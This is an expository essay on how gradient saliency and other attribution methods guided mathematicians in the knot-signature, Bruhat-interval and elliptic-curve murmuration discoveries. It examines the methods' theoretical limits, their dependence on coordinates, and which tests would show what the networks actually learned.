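One input is enough to show the difficulty. Take a baseline of 0 and an example at 1, and consider two models:

- The output of the first is $x$, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The output of the second rises to 2 at $x = \tfrac12$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling.

Completeness gives both a score of $1 - 0 = 1$. But a small increase in the input raises the first output and lowers the second, so the score doesn't determine which way the output will move.

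Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any two kinds of behaviour near an example. Under their assumptions, a person who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. The assumptions are that the input can vary continuously around the example, that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the model class is rich enough to contain suitable piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem covers the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found poor results in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets.

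The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which are correct for infinitesimally small changes. It therefore does not cover the knot project's method, though that method describes only local behavior. The theorem would apply if researchers replaced gradients with SHAP because it seems more principled. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler approach of varying the input and running the model many times. This is easy with twelve inputs, although the varied inputs may not belong to any real knot, as is also true of the small changes used to define a derivative.

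Taimeskhanov and Garreau show why different attribution methods often agree. They consider methods that are complete and linear and that assign a score of zero to any input the model ignores. For a smooth model, each input's score equals the model's derivative with respect to that input, times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the model's greatest curvature limits the remainder. A linear model has no curvature, so all these methods give identical scores.

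The virtual dimension is linear in the inputs used for the gradient experiment, which is one reason attribution worked so well there. The natural slope is strongly nonlinear in its inputs, so the choice of attribution method matters more. Agreement between two such methods can be weak evidence, because they may be computing nearly the same thing. In the knot project, the retrained network with three inputs is a more independent check than a second attribution method would be.

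Recent benchmarks test attribution on tables with known answers. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses twenty standardised inputs, of which five affect the label and fifteen are noise. In one dataset, the score for one class is $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$ and the score for another is $x_2x_3 + x_4$. The benchmark is close to a table of invariants in size and format, but its noise columns are easier to reject than the overlapping quantities that mathematicians usually supply. It also defines the right answer as the derivative of the true function times the input, which favours methods that compute something similar.

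*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises earlier tests for using one global ranking of inputs as the right answer when an input's contribution can vary between examples. Unlike Euler's formula and the virtual dimension, the natural slope has no single set of coefficients, so one bar chart could not be a complete answer even if the network had learned it perfectly.

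### Is a useful hint enough?

Davies and colleagues call their method a "test bed for intuition" and leave it to mathematicians to choose conjectures that are interesting and plausibly true. Used this way, attribution can be wrong quite often and still be worthwhile, because a bad hint wastes some time on a conjecture that fails on new examples or resists proof. The wrong sign in the E6 model caused no lasting error because the researchers saw what was really happening when they worked out the proof.

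This works well against false positives, but it does not help with false negatives. If a relevant input gets a low score, people drop it. No counterexample appears, because nobody has made a conjecture about that input, and proving something about the remaining inputs would not show that one is missing. This could easily have happened to the weight multiplicity if Dong and colleagues had not already known that it mattered.

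Checking for missed inputs takes little time compared with the mathematics that follows. According to Davies and colleagues, their models train within several hours on a machine with one graphics processor, so leaving out each of the twelve knot inputs in turn would take a few days at most. But this test can also miss related inputs, because a model can use one in place of another. On the triangular polyhedra, removing either $V$ or $E$ alone does not hurt the model, which fails only when both are missing. The researcher would have to know which inputs are related and remove them in groups.

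Another problem is that we see mainly the successes. Davis asked how many ways of presenting the Bruhat intervals the researchers had tried and how many had worked. He also pointed out that the 2021 results became famous because they used AI, which gives everyone involved a reason to emphasise AI's role. Still, he assumed that the researchers' account was accurate.

Aliniaeifard and Li provide one of the few published failures. They applied the original procedure to e-positivity, and it did not lead them to theorems already known in the field. They reached those theorems only after modifying the procedure to penalize false positives severely. Reporting only the modified version would have made the method look more reliable. PatternMiner's records also include investigations in which the trained models contributed little.

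Unpublished failures do not make the knot result doubtful. Someone who picked three of the twelve inputs at random would find the right three only once in 220 attempts on average, and training a new network on the wrong three would usually expose the mistake. But without a record of the failures, we can't estimate how often a new project will succeed. In 2023 Williamson wrote that it would be very interesting to find further examples in which saliency leads to conjectures and theorems, which suggests that he knew of few. If one attempt in twenty works, the method is still worth a day of computing, but a topologist might hesitate to spend months preparing the data.

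### Why a proof does not vindicate the scores

An attribution score describes one trained model on one set of examples, so its accuracy doesn't determine whether a conjecture about knots is true. People can follow a misleading score and still prove a theorem, or follow an accurate one to a false conjecture.

The triangular polyhedra show the first possibility. A researcher whose network had learned $2V-4$ might conclude that edges are irrelevant, conjecture $F = 2V-4$ and prove it. The theorem would be correct for these polyhedra, but the researcher would still be wrong about edges, since the number of edges also determines $F$. The knot project shows the second possibility, because attribution had picked out useful inputs but the first conjecture failed when the mathematicians chose the wrong bound for the error.

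Success also affects how people tell the story afterwards, because once a theorem exists, it is easy to find the quantities it uses in a ranking of twelve inputs. Chen and Jiang write in their textbook that the researchers noticed, after finding counterexamples, that the injectivity radius had a moderate score, and used this clue to repair the conjecture. Quanta Magazine instead credits the mathematicians' experience. Lackenby pointed to the scores in a talk after the proofs were finished.

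A fairer test would compare the scores with a formula on the same examples, as Dong and colleagues did for the virtual dimension. For the knots, one could take the derivatives of half the natural slope with respect to $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$, average their absolute values over the test set and compare them with the derivatives of the network's expected signature. A close match would be evidence that the scores reflect the relation in the data, at least for typical knots. The comparison would need only the released data and a trained network, and would not depend on a proof of the theorem.

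## Whether human concepts enter before the proof

Gradient saliency returns one number for each input, and people choose and name the inputs, so it can only rank quantities that somebody has already defined. In the knot project, the scores could pick out some of the twelve inputs, but the natural slope was not one of the twelve.

The scores can express only the human concepts that people supplied before the proof. Attribution can still lead to something new, because people can develop further ideas from the ranking.

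### The same function in other coordinates

Suppose we describe the same objects with different inputs. Let $x$ be the old inputs and $x' = Ax$ the new ones, where $A$ is a matrix with an inverse. Any model $f$ of the old inputs has an exact counterpart $g(x') = f(A^{-1}x')$, and the two make the same prediction for every object. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla g = (A^{-1})^{T}\,\nabla f.$$

Replacing the inputs $x$ with $Ax$ multiplies the gradient by the inverse transpose of $A$. If $A$ only rescales each input, the effect is the same as changing the units. If $A$ mixes the inputs, the importance assigned to one of them can fall to zero.

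Take Euler's formula again. With the numbers of vertices and edges as inputs, $F = E - V + 2$ and the gradient is $(-1, 1)$. Now keep $V$ but replace $E$ with $C = E - V + 1$, which graph theorists call the cycle rank. It counts the independent loops in the network of edges. The added constant doesn't affect the derivatives, so

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (A^{-1})^{T}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

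The formula is now $F = C + 1$. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and cycle rank 5, so both formulas give 6 faces.

The number of vertices, $V$, tied for the highest score in the first description but scores zero in the second, although it is the same quantity and no prediction has changed. The scores differ because we hold different quantities fixed while we vary $V$. In the first description, we add a vertex and keep the number of edges the same. In the second, we keep the number of loops the same, so we have to add an edge with each new vertex.

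The predicted effect of a change to an object does not depend on how the object is described. Slicing one corner off the cube raises $V$ by 2, $E$ by 3 and $C$ by 1. The first gradient gives $(-1)(2) + (1)(3) = 1$, the second gives $(0)(2) + (1)(1) = 1$, and the solid does gain one face. This effect cannot be recovered from a ranking of the inputs alone.

Preprocessing cannot pick out a correct description either. If we recombine the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal spread, any rotation of them will also be uncorrelated with equal spread. A rotation can turn the gradient $(3, 4)$ into $(5, 0)$, so which inputs appear to matter depends on which quantities somebody decided to name.

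### Where people's concepts came in

The two projects by Davies and colleagues drew on human concepts at every stage.

| Stage | Knots | Bruhat intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The signature | Coefficients of the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial |
| Inputs | Twelve named invariants | An unlabelled graph with two edge counts per node |
| Encoding | $\mu$ as a real and an imaginary part | A subgraph suggested by earlier theory |
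| Network | A standard design | A design modelled on known algorithms |
| Reading the scores | One bar for each invariant | Edges sorted by type of reflection |
| New concept | The natural slope | The hypercube decomposition |

Davies and colleagues write that the knot inputs represent the "most commonly interesting properties" of the hyperbolic structure but do not fully define it. Geometers had decided what was interesting long before anyone trained a network. Davis points out that the network received only uninterpreted numbers and no information about the shape of the knot.

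The team also chose how to encode $\mu$. They split every complex number into its real and imaginary parts, but they could have used its length $r$ and angle $\theta$, which would make the natural slope $\lambda\cos\theta/r$. For a cusp with $\lambda = 20$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$, the length is about 1.58 and the angle about 1.25 radians. The derivatives of half the slope are 3.2 with respect to $a$ and −2.4 with respect to $b$, but −1.3 with respect to $r$ and −6.0 with respect to $\theta$. Before any rescaling, the derivative for the angle is much larger in size than the one for the length, which would have given a geometer a stronger hint that the answer involved how far the parallelogram leans.

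The choice of graph greatly affected accuracy for the Bruhat intervals. Davis lists accuracies from 63% to 98% for the four coefficients when the network received the whole interval, and estimates that using the subgraph cut the error rate to about a fortieth. That estimate must describe the coefficients that improved most, since a coefficient already predicted with 98% accuracy had much less room to improve.

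Human categories entered again when the researchers added up the scores. $S_9$ has 36 reflections, with about 69 billion possible subsets, and the published test compared three groups that mathematicians could easily describe. Even whether a single edge counts as extremal depends on a convention. In the ten-node interval from the earlier section, one edge joins 2301 to 2031. It swaps the two middle positions, so it is not extremal if we label swaps by position. But it exchanges the entries 0 and 3, so it is extremal if we label swaps by their entries, as Blundell and colleagues do. The totals over thousands of intervals may come out much the same under both conventions, but the network had no access to either.

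Ju and Dong say that interpreting the output of such models requires deep mathematical insight. They add that the work is still partly manual, because people usually carry out the final proof and verification.

### New concepts from old names

Both projects nevertheless ended with concepts that nobody had held before. The natural slope is new even though it combines two familiar quantities, since every definition in mathematics is built from earlier terms. The concept of a prime number, for example, is new to someone who knows only multiplication. A fairer measure of novelty is how much work remained between the list of inputs and the new concept. For the slope, a geometer had to see that two of the quantities should be combined as a ratio, which the scores did not show.

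Quantities that humans have named are also better inputs than arbitrary coordinates. Geometers kept using $\lambda$ and $\mu$ because many other facts about cusps are simple in those terms. A network trained on random mixtures of the twelve inputs would have been equally accurate, but its top three attribution scores would probably have meant nothing to anyone.

The Bruhat intervals provide a stronger defence of the method. The scores were assigned to nodes without names, and the researchers introduced the names afterwards. Davis, who is sceptical about much else in the paper, accepts that this analysis gave the mathematicians information they had not anticipated. The hypercube decomposition is neither a node nor a type of reflection, so it was not among the possible answers when the researchers tallied the edges. Reflections helped people find the idea, but the general definition of a hypercube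 decomposition uses only the unlabelled graph.

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

In a third case, researchers found a pattern across about a thousand inputs instead of selecting a few of them. The pattern concerns elliptic curves, which have equations such as $y^2 + y = x^3 - x$. Number theorists want to know which fractions solve such an equation. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many of these solutions, and a curve of higher rank has infinitely many. Nobody has proved that any algorithm finds the rank of every curve.

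It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime $p$, which are pairs of whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for which the two sides of the equation leave the same remainder on division by $p$. The Frobenius trace is

$$a_p = p + 1 - \#E_p,$$

where $\#E_p$ is the number of solutions plus one extra solution "at infinity". The curve above has 16 solutions modulo 11, so $a_{11} = 12 - 17 = -5$. A low trace means many solutions. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured a link between the traces and the rank, and their conjecture is now a famous open problem. Another important number is the conductor, which measures a curve's complexity. Its prime factors are the primes at which the curve behaves badly.

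In *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2022), Yang-Hui He (not to be confused with Xuhua He or Jesse He), Lee and two others predicted the rank of an elliptic curve from its traces. Logistic regression on the first thousand traces separated rank 0 from rank 1 with 96% precision, and rank 0 from rank 2 with over 99%.

### What the weights contributed

The 2022 paper then applies principal component analysis to 8,600 curves of rank 0 or 1 with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000. Without using the ranks, this method finds the weighted sum of the traces that varies most from curve to curve. The sum separates the two ranks well, and the weights for successive primes rise and fall in a smooth wave. The paper presents the wave as a sign of hidden structure, and only then plots the average trace at each prime for each rank. These averages also form waves, which cross zero at about the same primes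 as the weights.

Reading the weights is nearly the same as plotting the averages if the difference between the groups is the main source of variation. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the lists of average traces for two groups of equal size. The difference between the groups adds a variance of $\tfrac14\|m_0 - m_1\|^2$ in the direction $m_0 - m_1$. The first component then points in that direction, so its weights are proportional to the differences between the averages.

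It is less clear which came first. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve 'Murmurations' Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), Kyu-Hwan Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why the classifiers worked so well. Pozdnyakov averaged the traces of curves with similar conductors and saw two waves. The article doesn't mention the weights. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes both routes and attributes the discovery to exploratory data analysis, in which the key step was deciding how to represent and average the data. The classifiers' success prompted the search, and the component's weights contained the explanation, but the published accounts don't establish that anyone needed the weights to find it.

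### The pattern and its scale

The 2026 account gives average traces for a small set of curves with conductors between 200 and 400, after grouping curves that share all their traces. There are 256 groups of even rank and 190 of odd rank.

| Prime | Average trace, even rank | Average trace, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 31 | −0.27 | −1.05 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
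| 67 | −1.65 | 0.32 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

Number theorists expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions and therefore lower traces. At the prime 13, the odd-rank curves, nearly all of which have rank 1, have lower traces than the even-rank curves, most of which have rank 0. The order is reversed at 53 and has switched back by 97.

The wave also keeps its shape as the conductors grow, provided we measure primes as a fraction of the conductor. He and colleagues fitted curves of the form $Ap^{\alpha}\sin(Bp^{\beta})$ to the averages. For rank 0, the fitted curve first returns to zero near $p = 450$ for conductors from 5,000 to 6,000, and near $p = 1{,}200$ for conductors from 14,000 to 15,000, which is about 8% of the conductor in both cases. Andrew Sutherland, who helps manage the database the team used, later found the same shape in a collection of more than a billion elliptic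 curves.

This discovery also relied on human concepts. The traces, the rank and the conductor were standard quantities, and the database happened to list its curves by conductor. Sutherland told Quanta Magazine that the waves would have disappeared under a different ordering. The choice of coordinates also mattered. Experts usually divide each trace by $2\sqrt p$, which puts it between −1 and 1, but Pozdnyakov did not. In the fit for conductors from 5,000 to 6,000, the wave is about 2.9 high at $p = 5{,}000$. After the usual division it would be about 0.02 high, which is easy to miss on a plot that runs from −1 to 1.

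The wave had no name, so the team named it after the flocking of starlings. We can use scores for twelve unordered invariants only to choose which invariants to keep. Primes have a natural order, so scores for a thousand of them can also form a shape, which need not match any existing concept.

He and colleagues suggest that the same approach would probably have uncovered the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture if no one had already made it, because the weights of a logistic regression come close to those in the conjecture's weighted sum. That seems plausible, though someone would first have had to choose traces as inputs. The researchers argue that centring the solution counts leads naturally to traces, but that is easier to see now that everyone uses them.

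### What mathematicians have proved about murmurations

In October 2023 Nina Zubrilina, a doctoral student at Princeton, proved an exact formula for a wave of this kind in modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions whose coefficients play the role of traces. According to *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025), her theorem applies to forms whose level, the counterpart of the conductor, is not divisible by the square of any prime. *On Murmurations and Trace Formulas* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) describes proofs for two more families.

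Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but few modular forms come from elliptic curves. The trace formulas used in such proofs sum over a whole family of forms and do not isolate the ones that come from elliptic curves. This is probably a large part of why the original pattern still lacks a proof.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet $L$-functions. The hypothesis describes where certain infinite series, built from repeating patterns in the whole numbers, equal zero. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports computer checks that confirm the result. Some earlier work on murmurations had to assume the hypothesis. *Murmurations in the Depth Aspect for Maass and Modular Forms*, which appeared in June 2026, assumes it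 for results that include modular forms whose level is a power of an odd prime, and the proof supplies that missing condition. A footnote in *Murmurations of Hecke L-Functions of Imaginary Quadratic Fields* (2025) explains that the hypothesis would allow averaging over shorter ranges, which the proof now makes possible.

Rubinstein's checks concern Dirichlet $L$-functions, not those of elliptic curves. The November proof therefore does not seem to settle the original pattern, because it does not help separate elliptic curves from the other modular forms.

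### Intuition, opacity and new words

Davies and colleagues present their method as a way to guide the intuition of expert mathematicians, and contrast it with using machine learning to generate conjectures directly. Davis objects to the word "intuition". Mathematicians, he argues, call an idea intuitive if it rests on a familiar sense of number, space or motion, or if it seems right without step-by-step reasoning. No teacher, he writes, tries to build a student's intuition by reporting a success rate and a list of features. He would say instead that the experiments marked many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying.

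Davis's description fits the knots better. The picture of a path that leaves the meridian at right angles is intuitive in his sense, and it came from geometry. The theorem relates the signature to the slope, which did not exist until people defined it. This counts against Moradifam's description of the network as an "intuition pump" that supplied a correlation for mathematicians to turn into a theorem. "Guiding intuition" suits the Bruhat intervals better than the knots, since the unexpected excess of extremal reflections led the mathematicians to ask what was special about them.

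The philosopher Eamon Duede starts from an older distinction between how people arrive at an idea and what justifies believing it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede argues that an opaque network does no harm to scientific knowledge if it helps only with discovery and something else provides the justification. A mathematical proof is about the clearest example of such a justification, so the theorems are justified even if the network is opaque. The argument does not establish whether the network had anything like the concepts in the theorems, and opacity can still hinder discovery if it causes people to overlook a relevant input.

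John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim focus more on the network itself. Their 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. It proposes new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. If they are right, a list of twelve established invariants may be a poor vocabulary for describing what the knot network learned.

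Mathematicians coined the terms "natural slope", "hypercube decomposition" and "murmuration" for patterns in knots, graphs and elliptic curves. These terms would support the proposal to coin new words for machine concepts only if somebody showed that a network used the concepts they name.

The Birch Test, a benchmark that colleagues at a 2023 research programme in Cambridge proposed half-jokingly, requires a discovery to be interpretable, non-trivial and automatic, meaning made without human intervention. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, judges that no major conjecture has passed. In his view, murmurations fail because people intervened in the discovery, and the knot result fails on non-triviality because its authors could prove it themselves. The verdict on the knot result seems harsh, since how quickly someone proves a result has little to do with how original its concepts are,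 but the result would fail anyway because its discovery was not automatic.

### Did the knot network compute the slope?

The knot theorem describes every hyperbolic knot in terms that people have defined, and it does not mention a network. Its proof therefore shows that the slope is a useful concept in topology, but is not evidence that the network used that concept.

Davies and colleagues found that a linear model using only the slope matched the network's 78% accuracy, and they take this to mean that the slope captures "all of the information about the signature" that the network had extracted. Equal accuracy cannot show that, because the two models could be wrong about different knots. If each is wrong about 22% of the knots and they never make a mistake on the same one, then both are right on the same knot only 56% of the time, and the network is right about every knot on which the slope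 fails. The real overlap is probably much larger, but we can't work it out from the two accuracy figures.

Gukov and colleagues are more careful about a similar case in string theory. A network had learned to predict the dimensions of certain spaces from algebraic geometry. Other researchers later found that the inputs divide into regions, and a simple polynomial gives the dimension in each. Gukov and colleagues note that this does not prove the network had used the regions.

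Several tests would give better evidence about the slope:

- **Shared mistakes.** The knot $12a_{52}$ has signature −8, but half its slope rounds to −10. A network that simply rounds half the slope should also answer −10. Knots like this are the most informative, because any two accurate models agree on most of the others.
- **Different cusps with the same slope.** For $\lambda = 20$, the pairs $(a,b) = (0.5, 1.5)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(2.5, 2.5)$ all give a slope of 4. A network that uses only the slope should give the same class probabilities for all three. Testers would need values that resemble those of real knots, since a network can behave oddly elsewhere.
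- **Changes inside the network.** Finding a number close to the slope among the activations would prove little, because twice the signature is usually close to the slope and any accurate network has to represent the signature. Activation patching could test whether replacing that number changes the answer. The best donors would again be knots whose signature differs from the rounded half-slope, since the two explanations then predict different answers.

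Davies and colleagues report the two accuracies but none of these tests. In later work, SHI-Labs' best network and the fitted model in cloud4scieng's test both predicted the signature more accurately than half the slope does, which suggests that they computed more than the slope.

### A test on networks that predict rank

*Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao Sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for Elliptic Curves* (Bieri, Costa and colleagues, 2026) compares the murmuration pattern with a network's sensitivities. The researchers trained networks to predict the rank from traces divided by $2\sqrt p$, with accuracies between 96.6% and 99.8% across four ranges of conductors. At each stage of training, they took the derivative of the network's score for each rank with respect to every trace. Keeping the signs of the derivatives made a wave visible.

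They compared the results with murmurations and with the Mestre–Nagao sum, a weighted sum of traces that number theorists have long used in searching for curves of high rank. Apart from an overall factor, it is

$$\sum_{p}\frac{\log p}{p}\,a_p = 2\sum_{p}\frac{\log p}{\sqrt p}\,\tilde a_p, \qquad \tilde a_p = \frac{a_p}{2\sqrt p}.$$

The two sides are equal, but they weight the primes differently. The prime with the largest weight is 3 on the left and 7 on the right. The weight for 2 is almost eight times the weight for 101 on the left, but only about 7% larger on the right. A comparison with saliency scores has to use the side that matches the network's inputs, as Bieri and colleagues did.

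Early in training, the saliency scores formed waves like murmurations. Later, they declined as the primes grew, much as the Mestre–Nagao weights do. When the networks received only primes up to 10,000, the waves were visible only for conductors up to 10,000. This fits the scale of the pattern, because the wave first returns to zero at primes about 8% the size of the conductor, and for a conductor of 300,000, primes up to 10,000 reach only about 3%. With primes up to the size of the conductor, the waves appeared in every conductor range and lasted longer in training, but the networks were slightly less accurate.

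The later scores are also harder to interpret. During the first three passes through the data, a linear formula with the derivatives as weights gave the same rank as the network for every curve in a sample of 1,000. By the end of training, the formula's median error was a substantial fraction of the score it was meant to explain.

Quanta Magazine presents the waves as the reason the original classifiers could determine ranks. That seems to be true of these later networks early in training, but only partly true at the end. Gradient saliency applied only to the finished networks would mostly have highlighted the Mestre–Nagao sum, which was already in the literature. Simple averages, and the weights of a method that was not given the ranks, showed the new pattern more clearly.
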